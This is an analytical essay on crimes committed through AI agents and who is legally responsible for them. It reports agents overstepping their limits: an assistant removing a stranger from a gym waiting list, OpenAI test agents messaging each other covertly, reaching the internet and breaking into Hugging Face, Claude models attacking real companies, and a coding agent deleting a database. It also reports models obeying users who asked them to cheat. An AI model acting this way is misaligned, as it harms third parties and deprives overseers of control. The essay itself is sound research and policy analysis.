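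Repair has received the least attention. Only 14 of the 452 safeguards remove or fix something an attacker has changed, and only two deal with recovery after an incident, such as by keeping audit trails or warning others who may be affected. This gap is serious because poisoned memory and malicious add-ons can stay in place after the owner notices the first bad action. The office could cancel its garlic bread and block the restaurant, but the agent might order more the following Friday unless somebody found and deleted the saved note.

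## Delegation, intent and legal responsibility

The owner of a hijacked agent is usually one of the victims. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something wrong while following its own user's instructions, because the instructions may not mention the wrongdoing. Some users prefer to leave it unstated, and others are horrified when they learn what the agent did. A court would have to distinguish between them, perhaps with little evidence beyond an instruction to make money.

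### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on how people's honesty changes when a machine acts for them. Most used a die-roll task that appears in hundreds of earlier studies. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning the reported number in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

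In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways:

- With explicit rules, they chose the number the program should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to spell the cheating out, for example by entering a six next to a one.
- With examples, they picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one inflated some of the rolls and one consisted entirely of sixes.
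- With a broad goal, they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five positions in between.

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | About 50% |
| A program with a broad goal | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid this. For example, someone can turn a dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie.

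The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Random choices among the three sets of examples would have given 33%. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories, but careless use of the dial would have raised the totals too. Carelessness is less likely to explain the drop from 95% to 75%, because a participant had to enter a false number to count as dishonest.

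Later studies used ordinary language, so that the same instruction could go to a person or a language model. In the die-roll version, 390 people wrote instructions, about a quarter of which, by their own account, asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though complying earned them more. But the models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax game, where hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

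Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message, but a dishonest user has no reason to add one. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, though most of the current models in Squire's furniture scam still took the buyers' money when asked.

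A game with 25 cents at stake is weak evidence about ransomware gangs. The participants were ordinary Americans who did not risk arrest, and a person willing to extort money from a hospital has little need for an interface that eases their conscience. The results are more relevant to offences by people who think of themselves as honest, such as tax evasion or misleading customers. The die-roll task does predict some real misconduct, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. Köbis and colleagues also mention a rental pricing program, marketed as a way to take every opportunity to raise prices, that engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord who would never call a competitor to agree on rents might still buy such software.

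The obedience result may matter for more serious crime, because people who refuse orders make it harder to commit. A dishonest manager who wants false accounts has to find a bookkeeper willing to write them, and an agent removes that difficulty. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

### The gym waiting list

Participants in the die-roll task at least knew that more profit meant more lying. When an AI system does something wrong that its user didn't order, the user may not have thought about breaking any rule.

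In August 2026 an Australian man known in the press as Andrew described how his AI assistant had booked his morning gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to websites, email and other services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant got around the gym's limits and booked classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third, and told him that it had "tested this" and the change had gone through. He asked it to put that person back, but it couldn't.

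The harm was small, and it was possible because the booking software didn't check who was cancelling whose place. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, noted in its statement on the case that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal. He had asked a question, and the agent treated it as an order. An approval step before the cancellation would have made the harm to somebody else obvious.

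Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story. ASD's statement refers to the ABC News report, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence for what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 is far better, and the harm was greater. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The task didn't include attacking other companies, and the test environment had no direct internet access.

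OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents got stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents weren't supposed to be in contact, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software system, and the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed. They also found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers there.

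The search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used exposed login details and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of its servers, take a limited amount of private data and obtain credentials for its internal messaging system. They also got into accounts belonging to users of other services.

Most of the agents already had the correct flag by then. They had read about the test online and reasoned that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. When another paused over the harm to a real company, a third agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

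### Four incidents with Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Each model was given a fictional scenario and told to retrieve a flag from a target machine. It was also told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The models weren't told which systems they were allowed to attack.

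| Model | What it did | Harm reported | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and carried on |
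| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. But by September, Anthropic had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

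The new conclusion rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real target made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

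These cases and the Hugging Face break-in are good evidence that an agent ordered to attack one thing may attack another. They are weaker evidence about agents on ordinary errands, such as Andrew's, which had no orders to attack anything. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use, but there are a few reports of similar behaviour outside security tests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent that mined cryptocurrency while Alibaba was training it, although its task didn't call for this, and another that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

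Not all of this is criminal. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from expectations but doesn't necessarily break a rule, from unlawful behaviour and from the narrower group of acts that criminal law punishes. Mining cryptocurrency on the developer's own computers might only be deviant. Criminal law covers breaking into another company's servers, but that alone doesn't make anyone guilty of a crime.

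### The guilty act and the guilty mind

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Both would have been present if Andrew had removed the stranger from the waiting list himself, knowing he had no right to. But his agent did it, and no person had the state of mind to match the act.

Under English law, the basic offence of unauthorised access to a computer requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. According to the published accounts, Andrew learned about the removal afterwards, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face. The only record of anyone considering at the time whether access was authorised is in the agents' reasoning, and a court can't convict an agent because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Anthropic's second thoughts about Claude also suggest that such reasoning would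 be poor evidence of a state of mind even if the law treated agents as persons.

Krook's main example is a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the people the agent hired to register the company and hold meetings may have thought it was a normal business. This is a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose makers can't predict or control them.

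Krook considers the liability of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers) in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable. This count makes the liability gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine concern the agent, which a court couldn't convict in any of the scenarios. Another concerns a user whom nobody can identify, which is a problem of detection and doesn't remove the user's liability.

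An art project came close to testing the question in 2014. The Swiss group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program, the Random Darknet Shopper, that spent up to $100 in bitcoin each week on a randomly chosen item from a dark-web market. A gallery in St Gallen displayed the purchases, which included ecstasy pills and a scan of a Hungarian passport. Prosecutors seized the exhibits in January 2015. They destroyed the drugs, later returned everything else, and didn't charge the artists. Campedelli lists an agent's purchase of illegal goods among real examples of crime "by" AI, and appears to mean this case.

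The program was much simpler than a modern agent because it chose what to buy at random. The artists never chose to buy ecstasy, but they sent the program to shop in a market well known for drugs. A dealer who used the same program to stock up could not easily have claimed that the drugs were unexpected. The prosecutors accepted that the exhibition served public debate, so no court had to decide whether random choice was a defence.

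### Recklessness and negligence

For some offences, a prosecutor can prove recklessness instead of intent. In English law, recklessness broadly means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A user who tells an agent to make money and has never heard of an agent breaking the law isn't reckless, but one who has caught the agent inventing customer reviews and repeats the order without adding limits may well be.

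Recklessness could therefore cover some of the people who set an agent to favour profit and prefer not to know what follows. It wouldn't be enough for the basic offence of unauthorised computer access, which requires knowledge. To establish recklessness, prosecutors would also have to prove what the user realised, although the user's earlier messages to the agent may be evidence of this.

A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk, if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence mostly leads to compensation rather than punishment, and English courts reserve criminal negligence for extreme cases, such as a disregard for other people's lives. Under one well-known test, which lawyers dispute, leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

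Suppose, with invented figures, that the company with the payments agent faces a 1% chance each month that the agent will send 20,000 euros to the wrong place. The expected loss is 200 euros a month. If an approval step would cost 80 euros a month in the bookkeeper's time and prevent nearly all such mistakes, the company is negligent if it doesn't use one.

It is difficult to estimate *P* for something that no agent has done before. Krook considers foreseeability the main obstacle to negligence claims over AI agents, but expects this obstacle to shrink as people learn what agents do. The incidents of 2026 have already made some kinds of harm easier to foresee, so a company that now runs an attack test with an open internet connection would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

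OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to the agents' message board, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, unknowingly wiping the message board, and resumed testing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

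This would be useful evidence in a negligence claim, but it wouldn't settle the claim. The earlier activity mostly affected OpenAI's own systems, so a court would have to decide whether that activity made an attack on an outside company foreseeable. OpenAI could also argue that it followed normal practice, since English law generally protects professionals who act as a responsible body of their peers would, provided the practice is logical. Running attack tests with fewer safeguards was common practice, but that doesn't justify continuing a test after an alert.

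### Complicity and company liability

People who help or encourage a crime can be guilty of it along with the person who commits it. This rule easily covers an operator who tells an agent to rob a bank and lets it recruit the robbers. It is less certain to apply when the agent goes further than the operator wanted, for instance by arranging a kidnapping as part of a fraud.

Krook, citing a 1985 decision, suggests that an operator who foresaw the additional crime as a possible outcome could be liable for it. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that a person intended to assist or encourage the crime. The gap in English law is therefore somewhat wider here than Krook's analysis implies.

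Companies are easier to find than anonymous users and can afford to pay, but convicting a company usually requires a guilty person. Krook explains that UK courts have looked for a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". The UK also has offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, which don't require a senior person to be guilty. But they still require a crime by a person associated with the company, and an AI agent isn't a person.

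Knowledge can also be spread across a company's teams. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. A prosecutor who had to find one person who knew all the relevant facts might fail, even if the company's employees together knew enough to act.

Australian law offers a way around this. In a 2024 consumer protection case, the judges accepted that a company's systems, policies and practices can reveal its state of mind. Krook would extend this idea to AI developers. A company with poor testing and no safety standards could then count as reckless without proof against any particular employee. The idea could also apply to users. If a company tells its agents to maximise profit, removes the approval steps and never reads the logs, that set-up is evidence of its attitude to the risk. Krook acknowledges that the proposal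 would require changes to civil and criminal law.

### Agents that hire people

An agent with a payment card can hire a person for work it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website that Krook describes, lets agents advertise physical jobs. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona and hand him a cold Pepsi.

Krook worries that an AI agent could split a crime into jobs that each look harmless. One person might rent a van for a bank robbery and another might drive it to an address, without either knowing about the robbery. English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime as an innocent agent (a legal term unrelated to AI) and holds the person behind the plan responsible. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their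 child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife wasn't.

That rule works well for directed misuse, because it places responsibility on the operator who wanted the robbery rather than on the workers or the AI agent. It fails if the AI agent came up with the plan itself, because responsibility then falls on software, and the user asked only for money. In the imagined kidnapping from the debate about AI risk, the people who thought they were staging a surprise party would be innocent agents of this kind.

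The workers can sometimes be prosecuted. To be guilty of helping with a crime, they must know its essential facts, but deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. Someone who agrees to receive a large sum from a stranger's agent and pass it on should be suspicious, since money mules do the same job for human criminals. Krook expects courts to develop a duty to check such requests as the risks become better known. Until then, the police may focus on the workers because they can't find anyone else, even when the workers are the least to blame.

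Krook shows that this kind of crime is possible but doesn't document a case in which an agent hired people to commit one. Some users describe RentAHuman as a scam, and Krook thinks that many of its advertisements are experiments or jokes. The legal problem would grow if hiring became routine. Kolt asks whether an agent may pass work on to other agents, human or artificial. Each additional agent would make it harder to show what the original user knew.

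### Prosecutions so far

Courts have had little chance to test any of this. The published accounts of the gym booking, the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude incidents don't mention criminal charges against anyone.

The nearest English case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in December 2021 after telling an AI companion about his plan. The chatbot replied that the plan was "very wise" and told him he could do it. At his sentencing in 2023, the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A human friend who had written the same messages could probably have been convicted as an accessory, since English courts have treated even "oh goody" as sufficient encouragement. But Chail had criminal intent himself, so the court could punish him without deciding what to do about the software.

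Directed misuse poses fewer legal problems for the same reason. The operators of the extortion campaigns and break-ins of 2025 and 2026 wanted the crimes to happen, so using an agent gives them no defence. Identifying and arresting them is harder.

### California's AB 316

California has dealt with part of the problem in civil law. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

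The law doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions, where the state still has to prove whatever state of mind the offence requires. It also doesn't make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was also at fault.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have been cooperating since the break-in, but if Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI couldn't escape liability by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that an attack on another company was unforeseeable, and Hugging Face could point to the alert of 27 June. An agent's independence often makes its actions hard to predict, so a good lawyer may be able to present much of the barred defence as an argument about foreseeability. The law mainly prevents defendants from treating that independence as a complete defence.

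### Liability without fault

Krook would go further and make some people liable without proof of intent or negligence. One model is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. The user of an agent with known criminal tendencies or no safeguards would be liable in the same way. Developers would face strict liability for large-scale harm to the public, as chemical manufacturers do for some kinds of pollution. Krook also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, but recognises that it could apply to legitimate researchers.

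The animal comparison solves less than it seems to, because everyone knows that a tiger is dangerous, while an agent may behave well for a year before it does something harmful. Krook admits that asking whether the user knew the agent was dangerous would probably bring foreseeability back in.

Strict liability makes more sense for compensation than for punishment. It seems reasonable that Andrew, who benefited from the agent, should compensate the stranger for the lost place. Giving him a criminal record would be harsh, and might discourage other users from reporting what their agents have done. The case for strict liability is stronger against companies that test agents' ability to attack software, because they choose the task, control the environment and can pay for better containment.

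Some scholars would hold the agent itself responsible. Krook rejects this as impractical because a user could open a new account and run the same model. Restricting the whole model, Krook argues, would penalise everyone else who uses it. Related proposals include designing agents to follow the law and giving them identifiers that lead back to a person. An identifier would help a court find the user, but the court would still have to decide what that user knew.

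## What the data show about autonomy and harm

Knowing how much more harm autonomous agents do could help courts and lawmakers decide who should be held responsible for an agent's actions. Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers have instead counted incidents, scored criminals' accounts, read criminals' conversations and tested what models can do alone.

### A registry of agent incidents

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to comparing levels of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and academic demonstrations, and compiled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They noted in each record whether the event caused realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence.

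The analysis of autonomy covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Each record is labelled by the most independent behaviour the agent showed in the event, regardless of what its maker advertised. The Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstration is labelled as an assistant case because the leak happened while Copilot was answering a user's question. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It is labelled semi-autonomous because a user had given it the task but nobody approved its commands. A bot called Remoteli is labelled fully autonomous because it kept choosing and publishing posts with nobody checking them.

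| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Real attacks and accidents | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last column is weaker evidence that risk rises with autonomy than it appears, because it closely follows the column before it, which shows how many of the records describe real attacks or accidents. The rest describe weaknesses that researchers reported to a vendor or demonstrated themselves. In the full registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and accidents involved harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records from researchers.

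The share of records with harm depends mainly on what researchers chose to study. They have published many demonstrations of attacks on assistants, which lowers the share of assistant records with harm but does not make assistants safer. One research website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records.

The share of an agent's registry records that show harm can be a misleading measure of how dangerous the agent is. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent with an approval step, another 10,000 use one without, and each agent harms ten companies. The two agents are equally dangerous. But if researchers publish 90 demonstrations against the first and ten against the second, a registry that includes both incidents and demonstrations will show harm in 10% of the first agent's records and 50% of the second's.

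Kumar and colleagues say their figures don't show an effect of autonomy. The registry doesn't include the number of agents in use at each level of autonomy, so nobody can calculate how often agents at each level cause harm. It also doesn't contain agents that are alike in everything except autonomy. The fully autonomous agents may also have had better models, more authority or riskier jobs.

Download figures don't show how autonomously people run AI agents. Stein counted downloads of tools for agents, but notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how it is configured, not on which tools it has. The same coding agent can ask for approval before every command or run with its permission checks switched off, and download counts don't distinguish between the two.

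The labels also create a problem when a person stops an agent at an approval step, because nobody sees how far the agent would have gone. Such events probably go unreported too, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that sources seldom report controls that worked. The registry therefore likely misses most cases in which an approval step worked. Only two of the 336 records in the comparison are real attacks or accidents involving approval-gated agents.

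As a check, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the percentages for the full registry as though every level of autonomy had the same mix of real events and research findings. The steep rise in harm with autonomy then disappeared, with harm appearing in 42% of assistant records, 41% of approval-gated ones, 34% of semi-autonomous ones and 45% of fully autonomous ones.

This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. Most real events enter the registry because somebody suffered harm, so holding the share of real events constant nearly holds harm constant too. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, the adjustment would hide much of that effect. The registry data are consistent with autonomy having a large effect or none.

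The 487 records also cover much more than crime. Of these, 92 had no attacker, and 87 of those 92 involved harm, often because an agent ran a destructive command or published something nobody had asked it to. These cases are evidence that agents do wrong without being told to and that accidents happen, but they provide little evidence about directed misuse. A criminal campaign also counts as one record, no matter how many victims it has.

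### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic's data are better for studying directed misuse because every account belonged to a user the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. They matched each user's requests to Claude against the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers operate, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

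The score adds three signals, which are how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how serious the actual or potential impact is. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, but nobody knows whether they released it. With invented marks out of ten, the account might get 8 for threat, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these marks gives zero, while adding them gives 16 out of 30.

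Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, since it would rather catch a malware writer before an attack. But an account can then score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the others, which would be a big improvement in six months but isn't impossible. The study also includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, and attackers who use Claude for more of an operation probably leave more detail behind.

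Part of the rise seems real. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network and automatically copying data out became more common, while requests for help with malware and phishing became less common. This suggests attackers were using Claude more during break-ins and less to prepare for them. But Claude also improved over the year, so the change could reflect greater capability as much as greater autonomy.

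Even so, most of these attackers did not use AI to run a break-in. Of the 832, 69% used it to develop malware and other tools, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The published intrusion cases, in which agents did much of the work inside the network, were therefore unusual among the accounts in this study.

The 54 accounts that used lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. That result may be partly circular, because they also report giving lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring. Accounts that used it would therefore tend to score higher whatever harm they did.

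About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code. People who used only the chatbot, only the programming interface or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If autonomy increased risk, one might expect users of a coding agent to have higher risk scores than users of a chatbot.

This is only weak evidence against an effect. Claude Code can run with or without an approval step, so we can't tell from the product alone how much autonomy an attacker gave it. All 832 people had also done something bad enough to get banned. Chatbot users who get banned may be unusually dangerous, which would hide a difference between chatbot users and coding-agent users in general.

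The study's strongest evidence that autonomy matters is a single case, GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025. The group scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers used. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to its scaffolding, which connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it choose and run one step after another.

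That explanation is plausible, but the score can't confirm it. GTG-1002 also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would raise its threat and impact marks even if people had typed every command. Separating the effect of scaffolding would require a comparison with a similar group that attacked similar targets without it. Guru and colleagues note that MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an agent that links attack stages by itself, so analysts who rely on the catalogue can't yet count such cases.

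### What criminals were discussing

Anthropic sees only people who use its models and get caught. Hughes and colleagues looked at a much wider group in a Cambridge-led study of criminal forums, which first appeared in March 2026, and found little disruption. Their collection of more than 100 million posts goes back over 15 years, but the main analysis used 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, closely read 575 threads from the larger sample, and still found "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" to the hacking side of cybercrime.

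Some of the later threads suggest that AI made software easier to produce without making crime more profitable. Forum members often announced finishing a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some discussed taking low-paid manual work to supplement their fraud income. This fits the simple model of criminal labour, in which making attacks easier helps less and less if collecting the money still takes a person's time.

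The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it leaves out invite-only groups, people who talk only in private, larger criminal organisations, and the state hacking groups in several of the published intrusion cases. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, a market in tools, guides and services would probably have appeared on the forums too. This argument is reasonable for ordinary criminals but weaker for state agencies, which have no reason to sell their methods to strangers.

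The forum data end in the month of ARTEX's release, before the framework could have had much effect. Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology and mostly adapts legitimate products. The spread of ARTEX, a security-testing tool that attackers adopted, partly fits this argument.

In September, there had not yet been a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase to match the growing number of known flaws (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise"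 in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

These statements can all be true. Attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily increasing the total, and victims may take weeks to discover and report a break-in. But given the November statement, the forum study seems out of date as a description of late 2026. It remains good evidence that the earlier spread of chatbots and coding assistants didn't transform ordinary cybercrime.

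The NCSC also said that attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that the tools their agents used gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It linked the lower cost of attacks to widely available attack frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely that it would fundamentally change their goals. This is roughly what one would expect if agents mainly save attackers time, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing approval steps from the effect of having a better model.

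### Whether agents can complete an attack alone

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, stated that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. It acknowledged an attack in which people had intervened only at important decisions.

The statement is now out of date for break-ins. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target, got in, moved around and took data without a person ordering any of it. Nobody made money from it. In the ARTEX attacks, people set the objective and did very little afterwards. The published cases still don't include a clear example of an "end to end" crime if that means choosing a victim, breaking in, collecting a payment and laundering it.

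Official tests show how quickly models have become able to break into computer networks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can take them over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, although it averaged only 22 steps per attempt. In May, the institute published results for a newer version of the same model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, covers the institute's hardest range so far.

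| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

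GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. The two networks in the May results were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way to take it over, so the models had to find their own. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

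The small number of attempts leaves some uncertainty. The difference between three and six successes out of ten could easily be chance. Twelve out of twelve is much more convincing, but a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get that result in about one of every 20 sets of twelve attempts. The jump from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to twelve with GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be explained by chance.

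The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result shows that the model can break into a fairly secure network on its own, but not that a criminal could do the same with the public version against a company whose staff were watching. The NCSC still told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

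In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange*, which introduced a public set of simulated networks, concluded that the best AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The December results show that this no longer holds for at least one difficult network. Finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware is still harder. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated elite, the top category.

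All these tests measure capability. The institute gives every model full autonomy, so the results show that a newer model can do more when left alone, but not how much difference the autonomy makes. To measure that, the institute would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra again with a person approving its actions.

Changing the model can also affect whether an agent stays within its orders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that behaves well in one test may not do so elsewhere. But a difference this large is another reason not to judge autonomy by comparing agents that run on different models.

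### Percentages from security vendors

Headline figures from security companies are even harder to interpret because they can combine uses of AI that involve very different levels of autonomy. If a company announced that 84% of ransomware attacks involve AI, for example, the figure could include both a gang that used a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note and a gang whose AI agents searched the victim's network all night.

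Guru and colleagues' data on 832 attackers could support very different headlines, depending on the definition used. All of the attackers used AI, 80% used a coding agent, 69% used AI to develop tools, and 6.5% used it to move through a network. The 80% figure counts everyone who used Claude Code, including any who approved each command, so it does not measure autonomy.

The figures also depend on which attacks are counted. A security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers, and it may infer that AI was involved from an unusually well-written email or a program's style. The FBI's figure of about 2% comes from victims' complaints about internet crime, so it need not contradict the 84%.

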